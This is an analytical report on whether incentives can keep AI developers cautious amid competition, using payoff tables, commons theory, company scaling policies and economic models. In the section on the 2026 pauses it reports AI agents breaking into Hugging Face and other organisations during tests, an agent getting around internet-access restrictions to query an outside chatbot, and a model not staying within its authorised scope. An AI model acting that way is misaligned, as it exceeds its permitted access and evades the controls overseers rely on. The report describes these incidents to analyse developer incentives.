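# Can incentives be redesigned so that caution survives competition?

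## Why a cautious competitor loses, and what it would take to change that

In a race to the bottom, each competitor gives up some safety or restraint to keep up with the others, until all of them are worse off than if they had all held back. This happens among fishing crews that share a fish stock, factories that share a river and, by many accounts, companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). Each competitor gains from its own speed or output, while much of the harm falls on people who do not share in the gain. A competitor that holds back loses ground to those that do not.

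The strength of this pull depends on the reward structure, meaning the rules and circumstances that determine what each party gains or loses from each choice. Legislatures, treaty conferences and industries can change such rules. The question is whether a change can make caution (giving up speed, output or profit now to lower a risk of harm) the better choice for a competitor that considers only its own interest, and whether the caution then lasts. A small example with numbers helps show what a new rule would have to achieve.

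### Two developers, four outcomes

Two frontier developers, companies that train the most capable AI models, each choose between caution and racing. Caution might mean some extra months of testing before a release. Racing means going faster than the developer would if the same limit bound both companies. The table shows one developer's payoffs, and the other's are the same. A payoff includes everything the developer cares about, such as revenue, reputation and its own share of the damage from an accident.

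| | Rival is cautious | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is cautious** | 6 | 0 |
| **Developer races** | 7 | 3 |

If the rival is cautious, a developer gets 7 by racing and 6 by being cautious. If the rival races, the developer gets 3 by racing and nothing by being cautious. Racing is better in both cases, so two developers who reason this way both race and get 3 each, although they would get 6 each if both were cautious. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects whom a prosecutor separately tempts to confess. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in early 1950, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts. The dilemma depends only on the order of the payoffs: racing alone beats joint caution, which beats joint racing, which beats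 being cautious alone.

Two motives push a developer towards racing here. One is temptation, the extra 1 it gets by racing against a cautious rival, also called the gain from defecting. The other is self-protection, the 3 it avoids losing by racing when its rival races too. With these numbers, the second motive is three times as strong as the first. A developer with no wish to get ahead by cutting corners may still race because it expects its rival to. It would lose the same 3 through unilateral restraint, which is caution by one competitor that does not bind the others. If both are racing and one slows down alone, its payoff drops from 3 to 0 and its rival's rises from 3 to 7.

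Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, applied this reasoning to AI companies while all three worked at OpenAI. They qualified its main assumption that coming first is worth a good deal. Firms that come second sometimes do better, because they can copy the leader's research and enter a market whose rules have already settled. If this held for AI, the 7 would shrink towards 6 or below it and the dilemma would go away. They also thought it implausible that companies care only about profit, and treated that as a worst case. They used "cooperation" to mean that each company keeps up an acceptable level of safety work, while remaining free to compete over everything else.

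### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a regulator now fines developers that race. The fine's effect on their choice depends on the expected penalty, *f*, which is the chance of detection times the fine. For example, a fine of 10 with a one-in-ten chance of detection gives an expected penalty of 1. Subtracting *f* from both racing payoffs leaves 7 − *f* against a cautious rival and 3 − *f* against a racing one.

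While *f* is below 1, nothing changes. When *f* is between 1 and 3, racing against a cautious rival brings less than 6, so the result is stable caution, in which no party gains by abandoning caution while the others keep to it. But racing against a rival that races still brings more than 0, so mutual racing is also stable. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's hunters, who can bring down a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. When *f* is above 3, caution is best whatever the rival does.

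When the penalty *f* is between 1 and 3, each developer's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Let *p* be the probability that a developer assigns to its rival's being cautious. Caution then has an expected payoff of 6*p*, and racing has *p*(7 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)(3 − *f*). Caution has the higher expected payoff when *p* is above (3 − *f*)/2. With a penalty of 1.5, a developer must be more than 75 percent sure that its rival will be cautious before it slows down; with a penalty of 2.5, it must be more than 25 percent sure. A developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to race or be cautious will race if the penalty is below 2 and hold back if it is above 2. With no penalty, *p* would have to be above 1.5, which is impossible, so no amount of trust is enough. Askell and colleagues make the general point that better payoffs lower the amount of trust that cooperation needs.

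It is easier to keep developers cautious than to stop them once they are racing. An expected penalty of 1.5 will keep two cautious developers cautious, but it won't stop two who are already racing, because each earns 1.5 and would earn 0 by slowing down alone. To stop the race, the penalty must exceed 3, or both must slow down at the same time, each trusting the other to do so. A rule adopted before a race starts can therefore be milder than one that has to stop it. A regulator that has stopped a race could then lower the penalty, provided it stays above 1.

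A penalty can only be so large, because a company cannot lose more than it has. Askell and colleagues note that this limit may lead companies to give too little weight to the worst accidents. If detection succeeds one time in ten, an expected penalty of 3 requires a fine of 30, more than four times what a developer earns by racing alone. Once the fine reaches the most a company can pay, only a better chance of detection will raise the expected penalty.

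### When the same rivals meet again

Developers release one model after another, and each can respond to what the other did last time. Let *d*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a developer puts on the next round compared with the present one. It reflects both impatience and the chance that there will be no next round, and game theorists call it the shadow of the future. Suppose each developer stays cautious until the other races, and then races forever, a strategy known as grim trigger. Caution in every round is worth 6/(1 − *d*). Racing brings 7 now and 3 in every later round, for a total of 7 + 3*d*/(1 − *d*). Caution is therefore at least as good when *d* is 1/4 or more, even without a regulator or fines.

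This assumes that defectors are always caught. Verification, the means of checking whether a party kept to the rule, is seldom that good. Suppose others detect a round of racing with probability *q*. The developer still gains 1 by racing for a round, but with probability *q* it then loses 3 in every later round. Those losses are worth 3*d*/(1 − *d*) today, so caution holds if *q* is at least (1 − *d*)/(3*d*).

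| Weight on the next round (*d*) | Lowest chance of detection per round that sustains caution (*q*) |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | none: even certain detection is too little |
| 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 3 |
| 0.75 | 1 in 9 |
| 0.9 | 1 in 27 |

Rather poor verification can therefore be enough if rivals care a lot about the future, but even perfect verification may not be if they don't. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, analyze this trade-off in general form and derive a limit on how strong players' incentives can be, given their patience and the precision of the monitoring. Precise monitoring must also avoid false alarms. Suppose punishment starts by mistake in one round in ten when both developers are cautious. At *d* = 0.5, the chance that real racing triggers punishment must then be about 47 percent instead of 33, because developers have less reason to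 protect a future that an error may ruin anyway.

A winner-take-all race lowers *d* because a rival that falls too far behind can no longer retaliate. If each round carries an 80 percent chance that the leader pulls permanently out of reach, *d* can be at most 0.2, and the threat of retaliation fails even when detection is certain. Askell and colleagues make the same point about very rapid AI progress, which they expect to resemble a game that the companies play only once. A bigger prize also weakens the threat because it raises the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff is 10 instead of 7, the lowest workable *d* under certain detection rises from 1/4 to 4/7.

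A known finishing line would make caution even harder to sustain. In the last round, neither competitor has retaliation to fear, so both race. Both foresee this in the round before, so they race then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. It is unclear whether AI development has such a line. Askell and colleagues considered the case for one speculative and thought that companies might instead race perpetually to stay ahead, which leaves more room for caution.

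Even under good conditions, repetition makes caution possible but doesn't guarantee it. Racing in every round is still an equilibrium of the repeated game, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and if two developers start out racing, neither has a reason to stop alone. The model also leaves out that caution comes in degrees, that companies may neglect safety without deciding to, and that an agreement can be too vague for anyone to tell whether a rival has broken it.

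### The commons, and two views of the remedy

Racing is closely related to extraction, which means taking private gain from something shared, such as a fish stock or public safety, while others bear part of the harm. The ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the best-known account in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). In his example, herders graze cattle on an open pasture. Each extra animal benefits only its owner, while all the herders share the damage to the grass, so each keeps adding animals until the pasture fails. Hardin's main concern was population growth, and his views on it have drawn heavy criticism. But he also applied the argument to pollution, using the example of a factory owner who sees no reason not to muddy the river that runs past his door. Risk from AI looks more like the muddy river than the pasture, because the developer puts a danger into the commons and takes nothing visible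 out.

Hardin put little faith in appeals to conscience, because they restrain only the considerate and leave the selfish better off. His remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", in which people accept a limit on themselves because it binds everyone else too. In the example, this means a common rule that binds every competitor at once, backed by an expected penalty larger than the gain from defecting.

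Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, agreed that the trap exists and disputed that its victims can never get out by themselves. The prosecutor keeps his prisoners apart. Fishers and farmers can talk to one another, and they can rewrite the rules they live under. She and her colleagues collected case studies from many countries. Of 44 groups of inshore fishers, none under government management, 33 had worked out informal rules about who could fish where and how; the other 11 had no organisation at all. The particular rules varied so much from place to place that she gave up looking for the ones that worked, and looked for broader features that the long-lived arrangements shared. These are her design principles, somewhat shortened:

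- clear boundaries around the resource and around the group that may use it;
- rules that fit local conditions, with costs in proportion to benefits;
- a say in the rules for most of the people whom they affect;
- monitors who are users themselves or who answer to the users;
- penalties that start very low and grow if someone keeps breaking the rules;
- quick and cheap ways to settle disputes;
- a government that recognises the users' right to make their own rules;
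- for resources that belong to a larger system, several layers of organisation.

Michael Cox and two colleagues later went through more than 100 studies that examined these principles, and about two-thirds of the studies supported them.

Low initial penalties are much milder than grim trigger, and Ostrom's group found no case in which users relied on that threat. Mild punishment can be enough if monitoring is good. When detection is certain, one round of racing as punishment, followed by a return to caution, is enough for any *d* of 1/3 or more. But milder punishment requires better detection. At *d* = 0.5, the required chance of detection is two in three, compared with one in three under grim trigger.

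In a field experiment in Colombia, Juan-Camilo Cardenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis tested an outside rule under weak detection. Villagers played a game in which they chose how much time to spend harvesting in a forest. In five villages, players had no rule but could talk face to face between rounds. In five others, the experimenters announced a limit set at the best level for the group, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection per round and a penalty for exceeding it. Players under the rule took more from the forest than those who could talk.

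Ostrom thought users sometimes fail. When the participants in her experiments were strangers who could not communicate, the results were roughly what the gloomy theory predicts, and many real groups have tried to organise and failed. Frontier developers resemble her fishers in that they are few and can talk to each other, within what competition law allows. The important difference is that fishers who ruin a fishery lose their own living, whereas much of the harm from an AI accident would fall on people outside the industry. Developers left to make their own rules might therefore settle on a level of risk that suits them but not the public.

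### Where a rule can act

A rule can shrink the prize for being first. If racing alone brought 5.5 instead of 7, mutual caution would be stable without a fine, though mutual racing would be stable too. Catch shares in fishing work this way by fixing each boat's portion before the season opens. A rule can also charge for harm, through fines or liability in court. This lowers both racing payoffs, and a large enough charge makes caution the better choice whatever the rival does.

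Rules that bind every developer address the other motive, self-protection. A developer that knows its rivals must also slow down need not fear the payoff of 0. The temptation of 1 remains, however, so a common rule without enforcement works only as far as developers trust each other. Verification is therefore worth improving in its own right. Better inspection raises the expected penalty for breaking the rule, even if the fine stays the same, and makes repeated dealings a stronger deterrent.

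Some competitors are outsiders whom the rule does not bind, such as a foreign firm or a state that has not joined a treaty. If an outsider races, caution again earns nothing for the developers who obey the rule, and they have strong reason to break it, lobby against it or leave. Askell and colleagues warn that AI companies can relocate fairly easily, so national rules may lead countries to compete for their business. A rule-maker can try to bring outsiders in, or to make staying outside worse for them than joining.

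Any of these changes can also serve the wrong people. Companies in a price war also face a collective action problem, but the public benefits when they fail to solve it, and competition law exists partly to stop them from solving it. A safety rule drafted by the leading firms may keep out smaller rivals while doing little about the danger. This is regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage, and it counts against a rule even when the firms obey it.

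### When customers pay for safety

In most industries, caution has some commercial advantages. If buyers know how safe a product is and care about it, they will pay less for a dangerous one or buy elsewhere, and a company that causes an accident loses its reputation as well as the lawsuit. A premium that customers pay to a visibly cautious developer has the same effect as the penalty on racing in the example. A premium above 1 makes mutual caution stable, and one above 3 makes caution the best choice whatever the other developer does. Drug companies gain a lot from reaching the market early, but they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that customers, courts, regulators and the industry's own rules together make the companies bear more of the cost of their failures.

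They doubted whether AI meets the conditions. Customers can't inspect a large neural network, just as airline passengers can't inspect flight software. Waiting for accidents to reveal which developer was careless is a poor method when an accident may be irreversible. Developers may not know how safe their systems are either, and one that overrates its system's safety will underspend on safety even without pressure from rivals. They wrote this in 2019, well before the public could subscribe to systems like today's, so their claims about customers were predictions.

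Harm to third parties is the harder problem, because better information does not remove it. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 cars over a possible brake fault that put pedestrians at risk as well as Volkswagen's customers. When a court system buys software to predict reoffending, defendants bear the consequences of its errors. Market pressure on AI developers is therefore likely to be uneven. A developer will lose a subscriber if its coding tool destroys their files, but a subscriber whose own work goes smoothly has little reason to pay extra for a safeguard that protects other people, such as one that stops the model from helping a stranger build a weapon.

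## AI companies' own safety promises, 2023 to 2026

Customers give AI developers little reason to protect people outside the market, but several developers promised to do so. They wrote down conditions under which they would slow down or stop, although no law required it. These promises barely changed their incentives, because a developer still risked falling behind its rivals if it kept its word, and breaking it would mainly damage its reputation and perhaps lead some staff to resign.

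### OpenAI's charter

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that late-stage work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race without time for safety precautions. It used AGI to mean systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first, and to start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

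If a company kept such a promise, the race would end, because the developer that was behind would drop out and the leader could then slow down. But OpenAI left the details to later agreements. It alone would judge whether a rival was close enough and safe enough, and a company that is behind has a motive to judge the leader unsafe.

*Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) described the charter clause as one way OpenAI's structure aligned its incentives with a good outcome. It also mentioned a cap on shareholders' returns, which was meant to stop OpenAI from chasing unlimited profit and deploying something catastrophic. The cap reduced the reward for being first. It lasted until 2025, when OpenAI reorganised as a public benefit corporation whose investors hold ordinary shares. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had left the charter clause out of a new statement of principles, but OpenAI's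 charter page still carried it in June.

### Anthropic's first policy and the Seoul commitments

In September 2023 OpenAI's rival Anthropic (2023) published a much more detailed promise, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, modelled on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. Anthropic's models were then at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Each level required security measures before training and further safeguards before release.

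Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safety measures for the next level. It would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing. The tests were to have a warning threshold set with a sixfold margin before the danger point. If a model reached that threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training.

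In the policy, Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and customers would keep their access to existing models during one. A pause would therefore have hurt its future position among competitors more than its current income.

In a footnote to the 2023 text, Anthropic ruled out measuring its own risk against that of other companies' models, because a rival's dangerous model "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" be dangerous. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, and even then Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments. Later that year, *Responsible Capability Scaling* described the protocols as ones Anthropic was adopting unilaterally and the pause as perhaps their most notable part.

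Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risk below its thresholds, with no exception for when competitors were less careful. But each company chose its own thresholds, so they had no common standard, and there was no inspector or penalty to enforce the commitments.

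### How rivals entered the text

The revisions added conditions about competitors. The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) restated the pledge as one not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But under a new footnote, if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, since this would add little to the total risk, and would make the case for regulation to the US government.

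OpenAI took a similar position in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which capabilities call for which safeguards. Under the revision, OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

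Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, went further by making delay depend on what other developers were doing. This condition appears in an appendix on competitors.

| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **When Anthropic commits to delay** | Whenever its safety measures lag behind its models | When it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and it has not yet matched them |
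| **If a close rival has weak safeguards** | It must still delay | It makes no commitment to delay |
| **When the delay may end** | When the required measures are in place | When it has a strong safety argument or no longer has a significant lead; in the case of careful rivals, when it has matched them |

"Highly capable" models here are those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. Anthropic's test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. The commitments to delay don't apply below that level. In version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, Anthropic kept the appendix but narrowed the threshold. It would not count the threshold as crossed if AI progress were constant or slowing, even if AI tools had made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been.

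The middle row of the table matters most for this report's question. A company gives up fairly little by being cautious when its rivals are careful or far behind. It gives up a lot when a careless rival is close, and the new policy contains no promise to wait in that situation.

### Anthropic's reasons and the replies

In version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened, so it gave up the unconditional pledge before the pledge had caused it to fall behind a competitor.

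Anthropic gave further reasons in an accompanying post, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). It had been hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that it was high. Longer laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were out before the results came in. Governments had moved slowly, and the political mood in the United States had turned towards competitiveness. Some of the safeguards for higher levels might also be impossible for one company to put in place alone. Anthropic cited a report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was not yet possible and would probably need help from the national security community.

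Anthropic was blunter in a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, also identifies the collective action problem as the main justification.

Anthropic already knew in 2023 that rivals might be careless, and it had refused in writing to treat that as an excuse. Its expectation of governments had since changed. Anthropic explained in the post that it had hoped the world would see the danger and help coordinate safeguards by the time the more burdensome levels arrived. The original pledge was unilateral on paper, but Anthropic was counting on a common rule being in place by then.

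In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that the policy had done some good but objected that Anthropic was replacing hard commitments with arguments that seemed reasonable to itself and its own judgment of whether the benefits exceeded the costs. He also thought that Anthropic had changed its requirements somewhat when they became inconvenient. One revision that fits this complaint came on 14 May 2025, when Anthropic stopped requiring its level 3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. It activated level 3 the same month. Anthropic said that the threats in question didn't depend much on employees stealing a model. That may well be right, but outsiders had no independent ruling to rely on.

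*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the new version by Anthropic employee Holden Karnofsky, led readers to argue about whether anyone had ever promised a unilateral pause. Some pointed out that earlier writing on such policies treated government action as the main hope and discussed escape clauses. One critic replied that it would be odd to read a promise to delay as conditional on others delaying too. On Anthropic's own policy, the critics have the stronger argument, because the 2023 footnote ruled out the conditional reading.

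It is harder to judge whether the revision was wise. Anthropic's argument depends on two claims that the company is poorly placed to assess: that its presence at the frontier makes the industry safer, and that no other developer would slow down if it paused. Any developer can make the same claims about itself, and if several do, each has a reason to continue because the others are continuing.

The promises had some effect where the burden of keeping them was manageable. Anthropic built filters that block dangerous questions about chemical and biological weapons, and it judged the burden of its level 3 safeguards reasonable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first policy, and legislators later drew on these frameworks.

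### What a clause about rivals does to stability

A condition about rivals does not always weaken a safety promise. If a developer stays cautious only as long as its rival does, racing can become unprofitable for the rival, as it does when the same developers compete repeatedly. A selfish rival has no such reason to hold back when the promise is unconditional.

For this to work, each side must be able to see what the other is doing, and the companies' clauses are weak on this point. Anthropic commits to match careful competitors only when it has strong evidence that all the relevant ones can make a strong safety case. If each of five developers independently had an 80 percent chance of being able to make one, the chance that all four of a company's rivals could do so would be only 41 percent. One secretive or careless company is enough to release the others from their commitments, even if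 it never promised anything itself. Anthropic warns in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

The condition about Anthropic's own lead has a different problem. It commits the company to delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", so a competitor can shorten the delay by speeding up. The competitor faces no penalty for racing, and the time available for safety work depends on how quickly the fastest competitor catches up.

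OpenAI's 2025 clause is milder, because it would allow only a limited, public adjustment after a rival's release. Safeguards could still weaken gradually if one company lowered its own to somewhat above a careless rival's, and a third company then used that lower level as the comparison for its own adjustment. Anthropic's 2026 policy pushes slightly in the opposite direction. The company will make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at similar or lower cost, but it does not commit to delaying its models for this, so the policy mainly encourages inexpensive improvements.

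Even a well-designed clause restrains a company only as long as the company chooses to keep it. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy in less than three years. Its board approves the changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent the company's public mission, and nobody outside Anthropic can veto them. With the payoffs in the example, the damage to a company's reputation from breaking a promise would have to exceed 3 to keep it cautious while its rival races. Investors, at least, don't seem to have penalized Anthropic that heavily for dropping its pledge. Later in 2026 it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, though many other factors contributed to that valuation.

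### The Defense Department dispute

A company can also lose business by limiting how customers use its model. Anthropic supplied Claude to the US military but refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. In late February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a step that also threatened its business with military contractors. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California blocked the measures while the case went on.

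Here a large customer imposed a loss on a supplier for holding to a limit, and a competitor took the business, which looks like the reverse of a premium for safety. But OpenAI said that its agreement contained similar limits, so it isn't clear how much restraint the department escaped by changing suppliers. The dispute was also about who decides how the military uses a tool, and had little to do with how fast a company trains its next model. Some customers favored the supplier that lost the business, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's American chart of free apps that weekend.

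### The pauses of 2026

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then slowed down on its own. For two weeks, it paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. With the right tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

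At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

In September, OpenAI paused work again, this time more broadly, halting training, evaluation and the use of tools by its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around restrictions on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards.

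OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI confirmed that it had held the model back and acknowledged that its safety requirements slow releases.

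These episodes show that a leading developer will give up weeks of work while rivals carry on. They are weaker evidence that it would do so before anything has gone wrong, because an incident changes the company's incentives. A company whose agents have just broken into someone else's servers risks lawsuits and political trouble if it happens again, and it has learned that its own controls don't work. Stopping to fix them may be in its own interest even if no rival stops. The 2023 policy was supposed to make the company pause earlier, in response to a test result, without pressure from a scandal.

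The shelved release comes closer to that, because internal tests led OpenAI to shelve it. But a model that oversteps its instructions often harms the customer using it, so market pressure alone gives a developer some reason to hold it back. OpenAI also made the decision after the Hugging Face break-in, when another public failure would have been especially damaging.

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the shift towards safety would come at a cost but would be worth it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). He was responding to a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a slower common pace, and he gave no figure for the cost. The most concrete figure concerns computing, where OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent in overhead, as Constantin (2026) reported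 in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. If that means a fifth more computing for the same work, a fixed supply of chips does about 17 percent less work. Unlike a two-week pause, this overhead continues for as long as the monitoring does.

No loss of revenue is visible so far. Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion in late September, while a report in mid-August had put it above $40 billion. These figures are unaudited, and the jump between them is so large that they may not measure the same thing. A pause would also take time to affect revenue, since customers pay for models that the company has already trained. The loss from delaying a model would come later, if buyers moved to a rival's better one. Anthropic has confidentially filed draft papers for a stock market listing, which should eventually make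 audited accounts public. No public figure isolates the effect of the pauses on either company's user numbers.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place with an Anthropic model in early September, at 53 points on Artificial Analysis's index of model quality. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and by the end of the month it led with 58. Given that release date, OpenAI's broader pause can hardly explain the lost lead. By shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI may have lost its chance to respond in October, but that depends on how good the model was and whether customers would have trusted it.

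At the end of November, OpenAI discussed its September pause again in *People must remain in control of the future*. It wrote that it had paused "at a real competitive cost" and was increasingly making such decisions without knowing whether other developers worked to comparable standards. It asked for shared standards so that more cautious companies would not be at a disadvantage. Anthropic had given much the same reason in February for no longer promising to pause alone.

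## The race between AI companies in models and in an experiment

Economists can use models to study how much more a common standard would achieve than one company's restraint, which nobody can test on the real industry. The models specify what each company stands to gain, and economists then work out how fast it would go. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman started this line of work with *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each can improve its chances by skimping on safety. Adding teams or increasing the enmity between them could make a disaster more likely. Three models from 2026 include more detail about what drives the companies, and their results differ on whether caution could last without government enforcement.

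### How a company chooses its speed

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three companies during a "takeoff period" that starts when AI systems can automate the engineering side of machine learning and ends when they surpass human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing among serving customers, safety research and capability research (which makes its AI systems stronger). Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent. The company chooses the share for capability research at the start and keeps it for the whole period.

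A higher research share shortens the period, but less than proportionally. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the companies do, so a slower company has more computing power when it reaches each later stage. Cutting the research share from 50 percent to 25 percent therefore lengthens the period only from 18 months to 22.

Keeping a powerful model in use adds risk every month, and training a stronger one, whose properties nobody knows yet, adds risk with each step up. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces both risks. A year of research cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been. Delay gives the companies more knowledge by the time they reach each stage, but it also keeps them at each stage longer. With Gan's numbers, delay reduces the overall danger. The risks add up to a cumulative hazard *H*, and the chance of catastrophe is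 1 − e^(−*H*), so a hazard of 1.39 means a 75 percent chance.

A catastrophe at any company destroys what all of them hoped to earn. If none happens, each company keeps a basic business, and one also wins a commercial prize worth three times as much. Arriving early improves a company's odds of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it. A company that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with one in three when all are level. Each company picks the research share that maximizes its expected payoff, taking the other companies' shares as given.

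### The hurdle for one more month

Suppose a company considers arriving one month later. Let *N* be the number of companies, *r* the monthly discount rate, *k* how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and *p* the prize's share of the total value. The delay reduces the company's expected payoff by a fraction *r* because its earnings come later, and by a further fraction *k*(*N* − 1)*p*/*N* because it is less likely to win the prize.

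The company's own research causes only one *N*th of the industry's danger, so its delay removes only one *N*th of the danger that a delay by everyone would remove. A racing company therefore accepts a month's delay only if the same delay by the whole industry would lower the cumulative hazard by at least *Nr* + *k*(*N* − 1)*p*, which is *N* times the company's loss from delaying.

Gan's baseline has three companies, with *r* = 0.25 percent, *k* = 0.075 and *p* = 0.5. The hurdle is then 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, which is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3 percent a month. Under a common rule, all three companies delay together, so none falls behind and the delay removes all the danger that a month can remove. Only *r* remains, so the hurdle falls to 0.25 percent a month, one thirty-third of what it was without the rule.

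If the chance of catastrophe starts at 75 percent, a racing company refuses to delay by a month unless an industry-wide delay would lower that chance by about 2 percentage points. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.06 of a percentage point is enough for the company to accept the delay.

In the model, a month of delay is worth 8.3 percent at a research share of 50 percent, and the contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 of that 8.3 percent. This is weaker evidence than it looks that the prize makes companies race, because Gan chose *k* to produce this result. Impatience and the danger that companies ignore can explain only 0.75 of the 8.3 percent, and the model contains nothing except the contest to explain the rest.

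### What a common rule would change

| | Research share of computing | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three companies race** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **They race, but speed doesn't affect the prize** | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **Common rule** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| **Common rule, delay of at most 12 months** | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| **Two companies race** | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
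| **Four or five companies race** | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The first row is an assumed scenario. The 18 months and the 75 percent are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed the 50 percent research share and fitted *k* to it. The other rows are the model's results, and they are only as reliable as these inputs.

A research share of 0.06 percent is close to a halt. The companies still finish in under six years because their computing keeps doubling. After 69 months, 0.06 percent of their computing is about 1.7 times all they had at the start. If the supply of chips grew more slowly, they would take much longer to finish at the same share. A government might also find it hard to hold an industry back for an extra four years. If the delay is capped at 12 months, the best common rule removes 28 points of risk instead of 69 points.

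Gan's formulas also show how strongly each company would be tempted to break the rule. The table gives one company's expected payoff, scaled so that its payoff when all three race is 1.

| | Both rivals keep to the rule | Both rivals race |
|---|---|---|
| **Company keeps to the rule** | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| **Company races** | 4.7 | 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the example with two developers, but here temptation is the stronger motive. Racing gains a company 1.4 if its rivals are cautious and saves it only 0.3 if they race. Assuring a company that its rivals will be cautious would therefore not be enough to keep it cautious. The expected penalty for racing would have to exceed 1.4, about 40 percent of what the company expects to earn under the rule. It might have to be higher, since a rule-breaker might earn more with a research share other than 50 percent.

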